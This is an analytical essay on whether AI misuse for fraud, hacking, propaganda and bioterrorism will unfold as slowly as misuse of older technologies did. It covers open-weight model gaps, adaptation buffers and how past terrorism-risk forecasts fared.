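For the misuse of technology, the dispute has made little practical difference so far. Even the deadliest attacks in the six case histories left nearly all of humanity alive to record them, so Q and the correction factor were both almost exactly 1. An engineered pandemic that could end humanity would have a much lower Q. But even if Thomas is right that the quiet years count in full, 53 of them are too few to rule out a rate of 5 percent a year.

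## Whether AI will follow the older technologies

The case histories might seem reassuring about AI. In the three cases with a firm date, non-state actors first caused mass harm with a technology 33, 92 and 111 years after it became available. Language models became easy to use in 2022, so if they followed even the shortest of those delays, non-state actors would not cause mass harm with them until 2055.

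The argument that history limits the pace of AI misuse in this way needs five premises:

1. AI will spread through society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.
2. Attackers take up a technology no faster than everyone else.
3. The worst attacks require materials, equipment and manual skill that software can't provide.
4. Few people want to commit mass murder, and AI won't change that.
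5. Defenders will have about as long to prepare as they had in the past.

Good evidence supports some of these premises. But the one about attackers looks false, and even the leading advocates of slow diffusion reject it.

### Adoption by ordinary users

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for slow change. It separates invention (new AI methods, such as large language models), innovation (products built with them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process through which adoption grows). Narayanan and Kapoor argue that every stage has speed limits. They rely mainly on the limits in the later stages, so they think their argument would hold even if invention became much faster.

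Where mistakes are dangerous, developers can't learn quickly by trial and error. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by trial and error, but it took more than two decades because safety limited how fast companies could expand each round of testing. Buyers have reasons for caution too. A sepsis detection tool from the software company Epic looked accurate in the company's own tests, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

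Data on older technologies support the claim that adoption takes decades, but they also show it speeding up. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 47 years after their invention, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years, also declining over time. The trend may be exaggerated because the data can't yet include long lags for recent technologies, but that probably can't account for a decline over two centuries.

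AI has already reached more than a billion people, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having access to a product, or trying it occasionally, is different from changing how one works. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes both that diffusion is slow and that strict speed limits apply.

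We don't have to settle that dispute to assess misuse, because a fraudster needs only an account to benefit from AI, while a factory gains little until it has reorganized its work.

### Adoption by attackers

Kapoor and Narayanan accept this point in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They say slow diffusion supports their view of jobs, but their view of misuse depends on the balance between attack and defence. Attackers don't have to wait for an organization to approve a tool and retrain its staff.

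Attackers can also tolerate much worse performance. A scam that failed two times in three would still be very profitable, while a sepsis detector with that failure rate is useless to a hospital. So the unreliability that slows adoption in medicine or law hardly slows fraud.

Two features of AI make the lags seen with older technologies even less relevant. A manufacturer had to make and ship every stick of dynamite, but copying a program costs almost nothing. One AI system also serves many purposes. A gang that learns to use a chatbot for scam emails can also use it to write malware or translate propaganda, whereas knowing how to use dynamite didn't help anyone forge a cheque. This is partly why the reference class problem is so awkward for AI.

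AI can supply skill as well as information. Someone who learns hacking from a textbook still has to do the work, while an AI agent can carry out much of the operation itself. AI has so far helped much less with laboratory work, where someone still has to handle the equipment.

Attackers face some organizational delays. Ransomware gangs took years after Bitcoin appeared to divide up their work, and Boko Haram's factions set up special units and brought in foreign trainers before their commanders relied on chatbots. A lone fraudster can start using a new tool the same afternoon, but a large criminal business or an armed group may need a few years.

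*AI as Normal Technology* also leaves out military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a separate subject. This is a large omission for anyone using their argument to claim that misuse will be limited, because states caused most of the mass harm in the case histories.

### Faster progress than forecasters expected

Most recent forecasts of AI progress were too low. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events. AI experts also expected too little, and only company leaders tended to expect slightly too much.

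Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, and the companies had $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

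These forecasts concern AI's capabilities and revenue, neither of which measures harm. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. So people can badly underestimate a technology and still be right about its wider effects.

Misuse could follow either pattern. Revenue rises as soon as people buy a product, while GDP rises only after firms have changed how they operate. Fraud seems closer to revenue, and a weapons programme with many stages seems closer to GDP. Todd's results give defenders a reason to prepare early, because a dangerous capability may arrive years before they expect it.

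### Physical steps and scarce motives

In their essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that someone planning a biological attack needs more than information. The attacker also has to get materials, use specialized equipment and apply practical know-how. Defenders can intervene at each of these steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These barriers are real for now, and the dispute over tacit knowledge is about how long they will last.

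They protect against only some kinds of misuse. Fraud, hacking and propaganda need a computer and an internet connection, which the attacker already has.

The premise about motive has a similar limit. Very few people want to kill strangers in large numbers, but many want money, and ransomware gangs have had no trouble recruiting. Even for mass murder, the rarity of the motive is less of a safeguard when more people have the necessary skill. To use invented numbers, if one person in a million wanted to commit mass murder, whatever their training, we would expect 0.01 such people among 10,000 with the skill, so most likely none. If better tools gave 10 million people the same skill, we would expect ten. Nobody knows the real figures, and the wish to kill may be more or less common among people who would take the trouble to learn than among others.

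### Monitoring by AI providers

AI could in one way be easier to control than any of the earlier technologies, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can read users' requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. A dynamite seller in 1880 might have remembered a customer, but he couldn't see what the customer did with the dynamite after leaving the shop.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that refusals will achieve much, because a model seldom has the context to tell whether a request is harmful. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be a marketer or a fraudster, and only the attacker knows how the separate tasks in an attack fit together. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, such as in email filters and browsers.

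This is a strong objection to relying on a model to judge one request at a time. It applies less to a provider that examines everything an account has done over several weeks, because the provider can notice when innocent-looking tasks add up to an intrusion. But an attacker can spread the work over several accounts or providers.

An attacker can also avoid providers by using an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that nobody can then detect misuse or enforce safeguards. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove the safeguards built into the model.

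Extortion became a large business only after criminals could use Bitcoin, which, unlike e-gold, had no operator for prosecutors to charge. Open-weight AI models similarly let criminals avoid an operator's supervision. But the supervised models are usually better, and the further open-weight models lag behind them, the more criminals give up by switching.

### How far open-weight models trail

The newest estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each major open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

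Other researchers measure different abilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published an estimate for general capability in May and one for hacking in October, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute also studied hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks each kind of model can complete.

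| Source | Ability | Date (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | May | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute, reported by Semafor | Hacking | August | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | September | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December | 3 months; 6 for the best US model |

The estimates agree fairly well, considering how much the methods differ. It's less clear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Mozilla found that the length of the tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Raschka's figures for the gap at release show no steady decline. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Ergo was 175 days behind in December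 2026.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that defenders should treat this gap as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited time in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

The buffer exists because training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. Toner estimates that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to an imaginary world where building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks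 a permanent ban on access to a dangerous AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

Her alternative is to use the time to prepare. To defend against hacking, governments could help power companies and other critical services improve their security, get new defensive tools into widely used software before attackers have equivalent models, and plan for recovery after a major attack. To defend against biological attacks, they could screen orders for risky materials, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also recommend reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They add that limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

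But the buffer is short by historical standards. Barry's estimate allows six or seven months for hacking, and earlier defences took much longer. Britain's Explosives Act came eight years after Nobel patented dynamite. American airports began screening all passengers about five years after hijackings surged in 1968. Even in wartime, British pilots waited some 20 months for ammunition that could reliably destroy an airship.

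The gap between open and closed models is only a rough measure of the buffer. The buffer is longer if a company has a capability privately before selling it, or if the best open models are too large for most attackers to run. It is shorter for attackers who can get around a closed model's safeguards, since they don't need to wait for an open one. Defensive work can also help attackers. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into attacks before users had received the update.

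To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay the open release of new capabilities and that researchers get better at predicting them so that preparation can begin before they exist. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. In the later trial, novices using mid-2025 models did no better than others, which suggests that her warning came early.

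She doesn't promise the approach will work. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or several threats could arrive within a few years of each other. A wave of critical software flaws in October 2026 gave an early impression of the strain and led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to reconsider his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert notes that the specialists who respond to such emergencies were overstretched, but he takes the extra people and money going into repairs as a sign that the system was working.

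### The closest older case for each kind of misuse

The premises hold for only some kinds of misuse, so it makes more sense to compare each kind with its own precedent than to ask whether AI misuse as a whole will develop slowly or quickly.

| AI misuse | Closest older case | What that case suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Extortion by encryption after 2013 | Fast growth, with large total losses |
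| Hacking | Consumer drones | Many new attackers, and defenders who adapt |
| Propaganda | Broadcasting | Most danger where a government controls the channel |
| Biological attack | Nerve agents | Few attempts, which mostly fall short |

Ransomware gangs had to wait for a safe way to collect money, but fraudsters who use AI already have payment methods and a criminal market that launders the proceeds. AI fraud could plausibly grow as fast as ransoms did after CryptoLocker. The growth would probably come from many modest thefts, since a single billion-dollar fraud would have to be forty times the size of the one against Arup. Unlike ransomware victims, though, the targets can protect themselves simply by hanging up and calling the supposed boss or relative on a number they know.

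AI is making hacking easier for beginners, somewhat as the Phantom did for flying drones. Drone attacks multiplied, but most did little harm, and defenders learned to stop more of them. Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic and compare AI to earlier automated tools for finding software flaws. Those tools were far better than any unaided human and free to everyone, yet they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that internet worms gave attackers a large advantage for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

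Hacking can do harm on a larger scale than a drone, because a flaw in common software exposes thousands of targets at once, while a drone hits only one. The NotPetya cyberattack did billions of dollars in damage in 2017 without modern AI. Of the four kinds of misuse, hacking therefore seems the most likely to cause mass harm soon, at least in financial terms.

The harm from AI propaganda, like that from radio propaganda, depends on what the audience already believes and who controls the channel. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that subjects in tests of AI persuasion have had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus they could give to charity. If they are right, cheap text and fake faces will matter less than control of a service that millions of people trust. A government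 that could dictate the answers of its country's most popular chatbot would inherit an audience, as Hitler did with German radio in 1933, whereas a covert network of fake accounts has to find one.

A biological attack most resembles Aum Shinrikyo's attempt to make sarin on a large scale. An AI system might have answered some of the cult's engineering questions, but it couldn't have repaired a leaking plant or kept the police away. The main difference is that a contagious disease, unlike sarin, can spread far beyond the place of the attack. Years of clumsy drone attacks warned defenders before the weapon worked well, but the first successful attack with a contagious pathogen could cause mass harm, as chlorine did at Ypres.

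## How forecasts of misuse have been made and how they fared

People have estimated the probability of mass-casualty terrorism for more than twenty years. The best-known forecasts of the 2000s gave roughly even odds or better that a disaster would happen within five to eighteen years. No terrorist attack clearly fulfilled them, although their wording is vague enough that this can be disputed. Newer forecasts break the problem into parts and give a probability of about 1 percent a year or less. They are more careful, but checking them would take centuries.

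### Three forecasts from the 2000s

| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey, 2005 | An attack with a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon | 2010 | As high as 50% |
| The same survey | The same | 2015 | As high as 70% |
| US commission, 2008 | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | "More likely than not" |
| Martin Rees, 2002 | A million casualties from "bioterror or bioerror" | 2020 | An even bet |

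Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate's Foreign Relations Committee, surveyed 85 security experts. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years at 16 percent, biological and chemical attacks at about 20 percent each, and an attack that spreads radioactive material at 27 percent. Later writers usually quote the combined figure of 50 percent, as Righetti (2025) does in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*.

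By 2010 the only serious candidates for a chemical attack were the chlorine bombs that al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch set off in 2006 and 2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told the journalist Peter Bergen that the blasts were killing people but the chlorine was not. Whether the bombings count as chemical attacks depends on whether the chlorine itself had to kill people. The ten-year forecast did better if attacks by governments count, because the Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin in 2013. Government attacks probably should count, since the survey separately asked whether a nuclear attack was more likely to come from terrorists or from a government.

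The 2008 forecast came from a commission that Congress had set up, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. The commission said that "unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency", it was "more likely than not that a weapon of mass destruction will be used" by terrorists somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. If no attack happened, the commission could say that governments had listened, but this would have been hard to argue because in January 2010 it gave the US government an F for its readiness to respond to a biological attack.

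Whether the forecast came true also depends on what "weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) means. American criminal law defines the term broadly enough to cover ordinary bombs, and prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using one in April 2013. That same month, someone mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator. By the legal definition, the forecast came true eight months before its deadline, but hardly anyone who read the commission's report would have taken the term to include a pressure cooker bomb.

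Rees, a British astronomer, made his prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later bet against him. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties, so Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory and wrong if it passed to people from animals. In September 2026 Bergen still called the virus's origin unsettled. Neither origin would make COVID-19 a case of misuse, because a laboratory escape is an accident.

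### What the misses show

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the five-year Lugar figure could not have scored well or badly. The 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if Syria's sarin attack counts and 0.49 if it does not. The commission gave no number, so its score would be 0.26 if it meant 51 percent and 0.90 if it meant 95 percent.

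If we read the forecasts generously to the sceptics, the five-year Lugar forecast, the commission's and Rees's all failed. If the three events were independent and each had an even chance, the probability that none would happen was one in eight. If each had only a 5 percent chance, that probability was about 86 percent. With independent events, the three misses would therefore favour the lower figure by roughly seven to one. The actual evidence is weaker, because the periods overlap and the same obstacles, such as a lack of skill among terrorists, would have prevented more than one of the events.

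Judging by the record, these forecasters seem to have been too pessimistic, but we can't tell by how much. In an earlier review that Righetti cites, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned that checking forecasts of rare events against the past yields little information. Experts can also reach very different answers with similar models, as Matthew Bunn and John Mueller did on nuclear terrorism.

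Forecasts of misuse have erred in both directions. People seem to have overestimated what terrorists would do while underestimating the technology. Denning and Baugh's growth rates for encryption implied far more encrypted wiretaps in 2007 than there were. The 2018 report on malicious AI was right about faked voices but wrong about drone swarms. Todd found that most forecasters had underestimated AI's abilities.

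### Bergen on hype and AI

Bergen's September 2026 article is partly about the harm a bad forecast can do. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because senior officials worried that Saddam Hussein might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed about 200,000 Iraqi civilians and more than 4,400 American service members. The war also helped to create the group that set off the chlorine bombs. A forecast can thus change the events it predicts, which makes its accuracy even harder to judge.

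Bergen calls the fears of those years hype, but thinks terrorists will probably be able to create pathogens with AI and synthetic biology. Both claims can be true, because he argues that terrorists failed in the past due to high technical barriers, and those barriers can fall. Similarly, someone who thought in 1905 that aeroplanes were no threat to London could reasonably have changed their mind by 1915.

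His evidence for the second claim is weaker than for the first. He notes that Stanford scientists used AI to design and make 16 new viruses in 2026, but also that such work is highly complex and needs special laboratories. He cites studies showing that terrorists are often well educated, but they most often studied engineering, which is little help in growing a virus. He also finds the warnings more believable because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. Industry leaders do know the technology better, but they benefit when people believe their products are enormously powerful, and understanding a model's abilities is not enough to predict how terrorists will use it.

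Bergen's argument also has a gap. His second reason why earlier predictions failed is that terrorists have easier ways to kill. The gunman who murdered 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 had no training from any terrorist group, and he killed about ten times as many people as the anthrax letters did. AI could teach someone microbiology, but guns would still be as easy to buy in Florida. If easier methods explain much of why the earlier predictions failed, better technology will change less than Bergen expects.

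Lawson (2026) draws a more sceptical lesson from the same history in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*. Lawson argues that officials in the late 1990s had imagined too much, contrary to the 9/11 Commission's verdict of a "failure of imagination". They were worrying about biological and cyber terrorism, the two dangers that people now associate with AI, while al-Qaeda was preparing to hijack airliners. Officials and commentators marked the 25th anniversary of September 11 by warning that AI could bring a comparable surprise, and some repeated the Commission's verdict.

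Lawson, who was a student working on these subjects at the time, documents well that officials had such fears. It's harder to show that the fears caused them to miss the plot. Bergen argues instead that the CIA sent many warnings about al-Qaeda in the spring and summer of 2001, and that senior officials discounted them because they were preoccupied with hostile states. At least one of the exotic threats was also real, since the anthrax letters arrived within weeks of the hijackings, although they killed only five people.

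Other sceptics avoid numbers. An article published by the Combating Terrorism Center in May 2026 argues that many expected AI threats remain hypothetical and that terrorists prefer cheap and reliable tools. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Both may be right, but it would be hard to tell in 2036 whether they were, because a cumulative change can also become very large.

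### A model of lone attackers

Righetti's report for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, replaces the single guess with a chain of smaller ones. It covers one scenario, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately starts an epidemic. The report defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 additional deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. It excludes states, large organizations like Aum Shinrikyo, and anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person.

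The model multiplies the number of people with enough money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also do it in the real world, the share who would try in a given year, and the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic. It does this for three groups and adds the results. It then uses the number of deaths to convert the probability into expected harm.

The AI scenario assumes a trial has shown that AI enables an additional 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make an influenza virus. It also assumes that AI can help novices write attack plans that a panel of security experts considers satisfactory. In the table below, an arrow shows how an input changes in that scenario. The bottom row is calculated from the rows above it.

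| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational figure | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.04% → 0.87% | 0.01% → 0.26% |

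Without AI, one percent of the 20 million graduates, or 200,000 people, could make a virus in a laboratory. A third of them, 66,000, would also manage it outside one without being stopped. If 0.03 in a million try each year, there would be about 0.002 successful attempts a year, or one every 500 years. One in five of those would become an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is 0.04 percent a year. With AI, the same steps give 2.2 million people who could make a virus in a laboratory, 726,000 who would also manage it outside one, 0.044 successful attempts a year, and a 0.87 percent chance of an epidemic each year.

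Righetti's summary labels the operational figure as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the arithmetic works only if it is the share who get through. Elsewhere the report defines the same input as a success rate. Using the summary's label literally would produce a total of about 2.4 percent a year with AI, more than twice the published result.

The three groups add up to 0.17 percent a year without AI and 1.4 percent with it. The published figures, 0.15 and about 1.0 percent, come from a simulation that draws each input from a range of values, so the rounded figures in the table only approximate them.

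Without AI, about 70 percent of the risk comes from the small group with doctorates. With AI, more than 60 percent comes from the graduates, because there are so many of them and their laboratory success rises elevenfold. Although the scenario includes help with planning, the model leaves the operational figure unchanged and instead assumes that twice as many people in the two less-trained groups will try. Without that doubling, the total with AI would be about 0.8 percent.

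### How uncertain the estimate is

The 90 percent range for the yearly chance runs from 0.02 to 1.4 percent without AI and from 0.15 to 13 percent with it. The top of the first range is therefore above the central estimate of the second. The ranges can overlap even though AI raises the risk in this scenario, because both calculations share some inputs, such as the number of people. If the true number is lower than Righetti thinks, both results fall together. The model leaves much more uncertainty about how high the risk is than about whether it would rise, because the scenario assumes that it would.

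Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's analysis and gave their own estimates. Their median was 0.1 percent a year without AI (range 0.01 to 1 percent) and 0.6 percent with AI (range 0.1 to 3.3 percent). Their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because they had seen Righetti's figures and may have stayed close to them.

The remaining difference could still matter for a decision. Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and values the additional 12,000 at about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework counts a harm as severe. The reviewers' medians rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths. At the same value per death, the additional 6,000 come to about $50 billion, half the threshold. So whether the scenario counts as severe depends on a disagreement far smaller than the uncertainty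 in either estimate.

### Which inputs rest on evidence

Righetti grades the evidence for each input. He gives the evidence for the number of people a high grade because it starts from statistics. American universities award about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year. Righetti multiplies that by 16 years of graduates, by 0.6 for the share who could afford the equipment, and by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. He rounds the result, about 87,000, up to 100,000, then raises it to 150,000 after comparing it with private data.

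The death toll also gets a high grade, since historians and epidemiologists have studied many natural pandemics. But nobody has seen a deliberate one, and plausible tolls still range from 100,000 to 10 million deaths.

Righetti uses past terrorism mainly to estimate how long would-be attackers persist. He then uses that estimate to work out their chance of success in the laboratory, since someone who gives up after six weeks is unlikely to learn virology. In case studies of bomb plots and biological crimes, between 5 and 45 percent of the perpetrators who had spent a month on a plot were still working on it after a year. Righetti assumes that the figure is 8 percent and that the number still trying halves each time the period doubles. As a rough check, he looked at how long people keep to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, for which there is plenty of data.

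The other inputs are mostly judgement. There is no direct evidence on operational success. The evidence on laboratory success, the share of people who would try and the chance of an epidemic is graded low, and a tenfold error in any of them would put the result off by a factor of ten.

Someone could check the share who would try against the number of known attempts. If people without the ability try as often as people with it, applying that share to the whole population of each group implies that two or three people a year worldwide spend at least a month trying to make a virus as a weapon, and that nearly all of them fail. Carus confirmed only 43 cases in the twentieth century in which someone used, acquired or showed interest in any biological agent. One person working at home for a month might leave no trace, and intelligence agencies may know of cases they haven't published. But if agencies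 have found almost no such attempts, the model's figure is probably too high.

Researchers have since tested whether AI improves laboratory success. In the trial with 153 novices, those with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. Righetti's scenario requires a 10-point improvement, so the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached it. His 1.0 percent is the risk if AI provides that improvement, and he doesn't estimate when it will.

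The past 53 years without an attack are also too short a record to show which rate is right. The chance of having no epidemic of this kind in that time was 92 percent if the risk was 0.15 percent a year, and 59 percent if it was 1 percent a year. It would take about 270 years without one to shift the odds between the two rates by a factor of ten toward the lower one.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys

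Some of the judgement in Righetti's model comes from a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters, published in 2025 by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The respondents expected lone attackers to give up sooner than Righetti expects. They estimated that, of those who spent a month on a plot, about 5 percent would continue for a year and 1 percent for two years.

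The median expert in the survey also put the overall risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent a year, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. These estimates are for a different event from Righetti's, though the numbers are close. The survey's death threshold was ten times higher, and its question did not limit the cause to lone attackers. Righetti also drew on the survey for his own inputs, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

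The survey's most useful result was its mistaken forecast of when AI would reach that score. Most of the forecasters expected this to happen only after 2030, but testing showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by the time the survey came out. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied that the risk was already 1.5 percent a year. But they had probably chosen the score as a sign that AI could guide a novice through the work, and the later trial found no clear benefit to novices. The forecasters may therefore have made two errors, expecting AI to pass the test too late, which would make their estimate of current risk too low, and reading too much into a pass, which would make it too high.

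A later round covers more than biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions put to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The questions cover a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population, one of that scale caused directly by AI, smaller AI disasters, financial losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model.

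The cybercrime question is the least dramatic, but it may be the most valuable because researchers can compare the answers with new loss figures every year and find out which group of forecasters deserves more trust. They can't repeatedly test forecasts of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people. A bad record on cybercrime would be a reason to discount a forecaster's other answers, though a good record wouldn't prove that the forecaster could predict pandemics.

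### Predicting how an attack will happen

In October 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, published a pre-mortem on AI-enabled terrorism. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out why. Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee and their co-authors ask which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major attack. They end with two invented scenarios and nine predictions, which they call falsifiable, about how a cyber, biological or chemical attack might occur.

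Casper explained the approach in an interview for Pazzanese's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026). To count as major, a terrorist attack must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The paper borrows these thresholds from laws on advanced AI. They are much clearer than "weapon of mass destruction" and lower than the threshold of 100 deaths for mass harm. The Tokyo subway attack, with 13 deaths and thousands of injuries, would probably have qualified if AI had helped.

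Casper thinks two features of such an attack are fairly easy to predict. It will probably be biological, chemical or cyber, since those are the dangers companies and government institutes already test for. It will also probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

The first of these predictions could be proved wrong by an attacker who uses AI to plan an ordinary bombing, as former members of Boko Haram say they did, and kills more than 50 people without any significant biology, chemistry or hacking. The second is much harder to refute because it rules out only an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model, and few observers will describe a model's safeguards as good once it has helped someone kill 50 people. The second prediction would be stronger if it named, in advance, the models that count as well safeguarded.

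Predictions about how an attack will happen also differ from Lugar's or Righetti's in that nobody can score them until an attack occurs. They can be useful before then, because a company that agrees with the second prediction knows where to focus its effort, but they don't help anyone estimate how likely an attack is.

It would also be hard to decide whether an attack was "AI-enabled". For a question about cyberattacks by states, the RAND Forecasting Initiative counts an attack if credible reports call it "AI-enabled", "AI-powered" or something similar, and it lists who may attribute the attack to a state, such as a G20 government or a major security company. Rules like these would have given the 2008 commission's forecast a clear result. But the result would depend on how people describe an attack, not on how much AI contributed. Under a similar rule for terrorism in 2025, the Delhi car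 bomb might have counted, because several published accounts blamed ChatGPT for the explosion, although nobody has shown that it helped to cause it.
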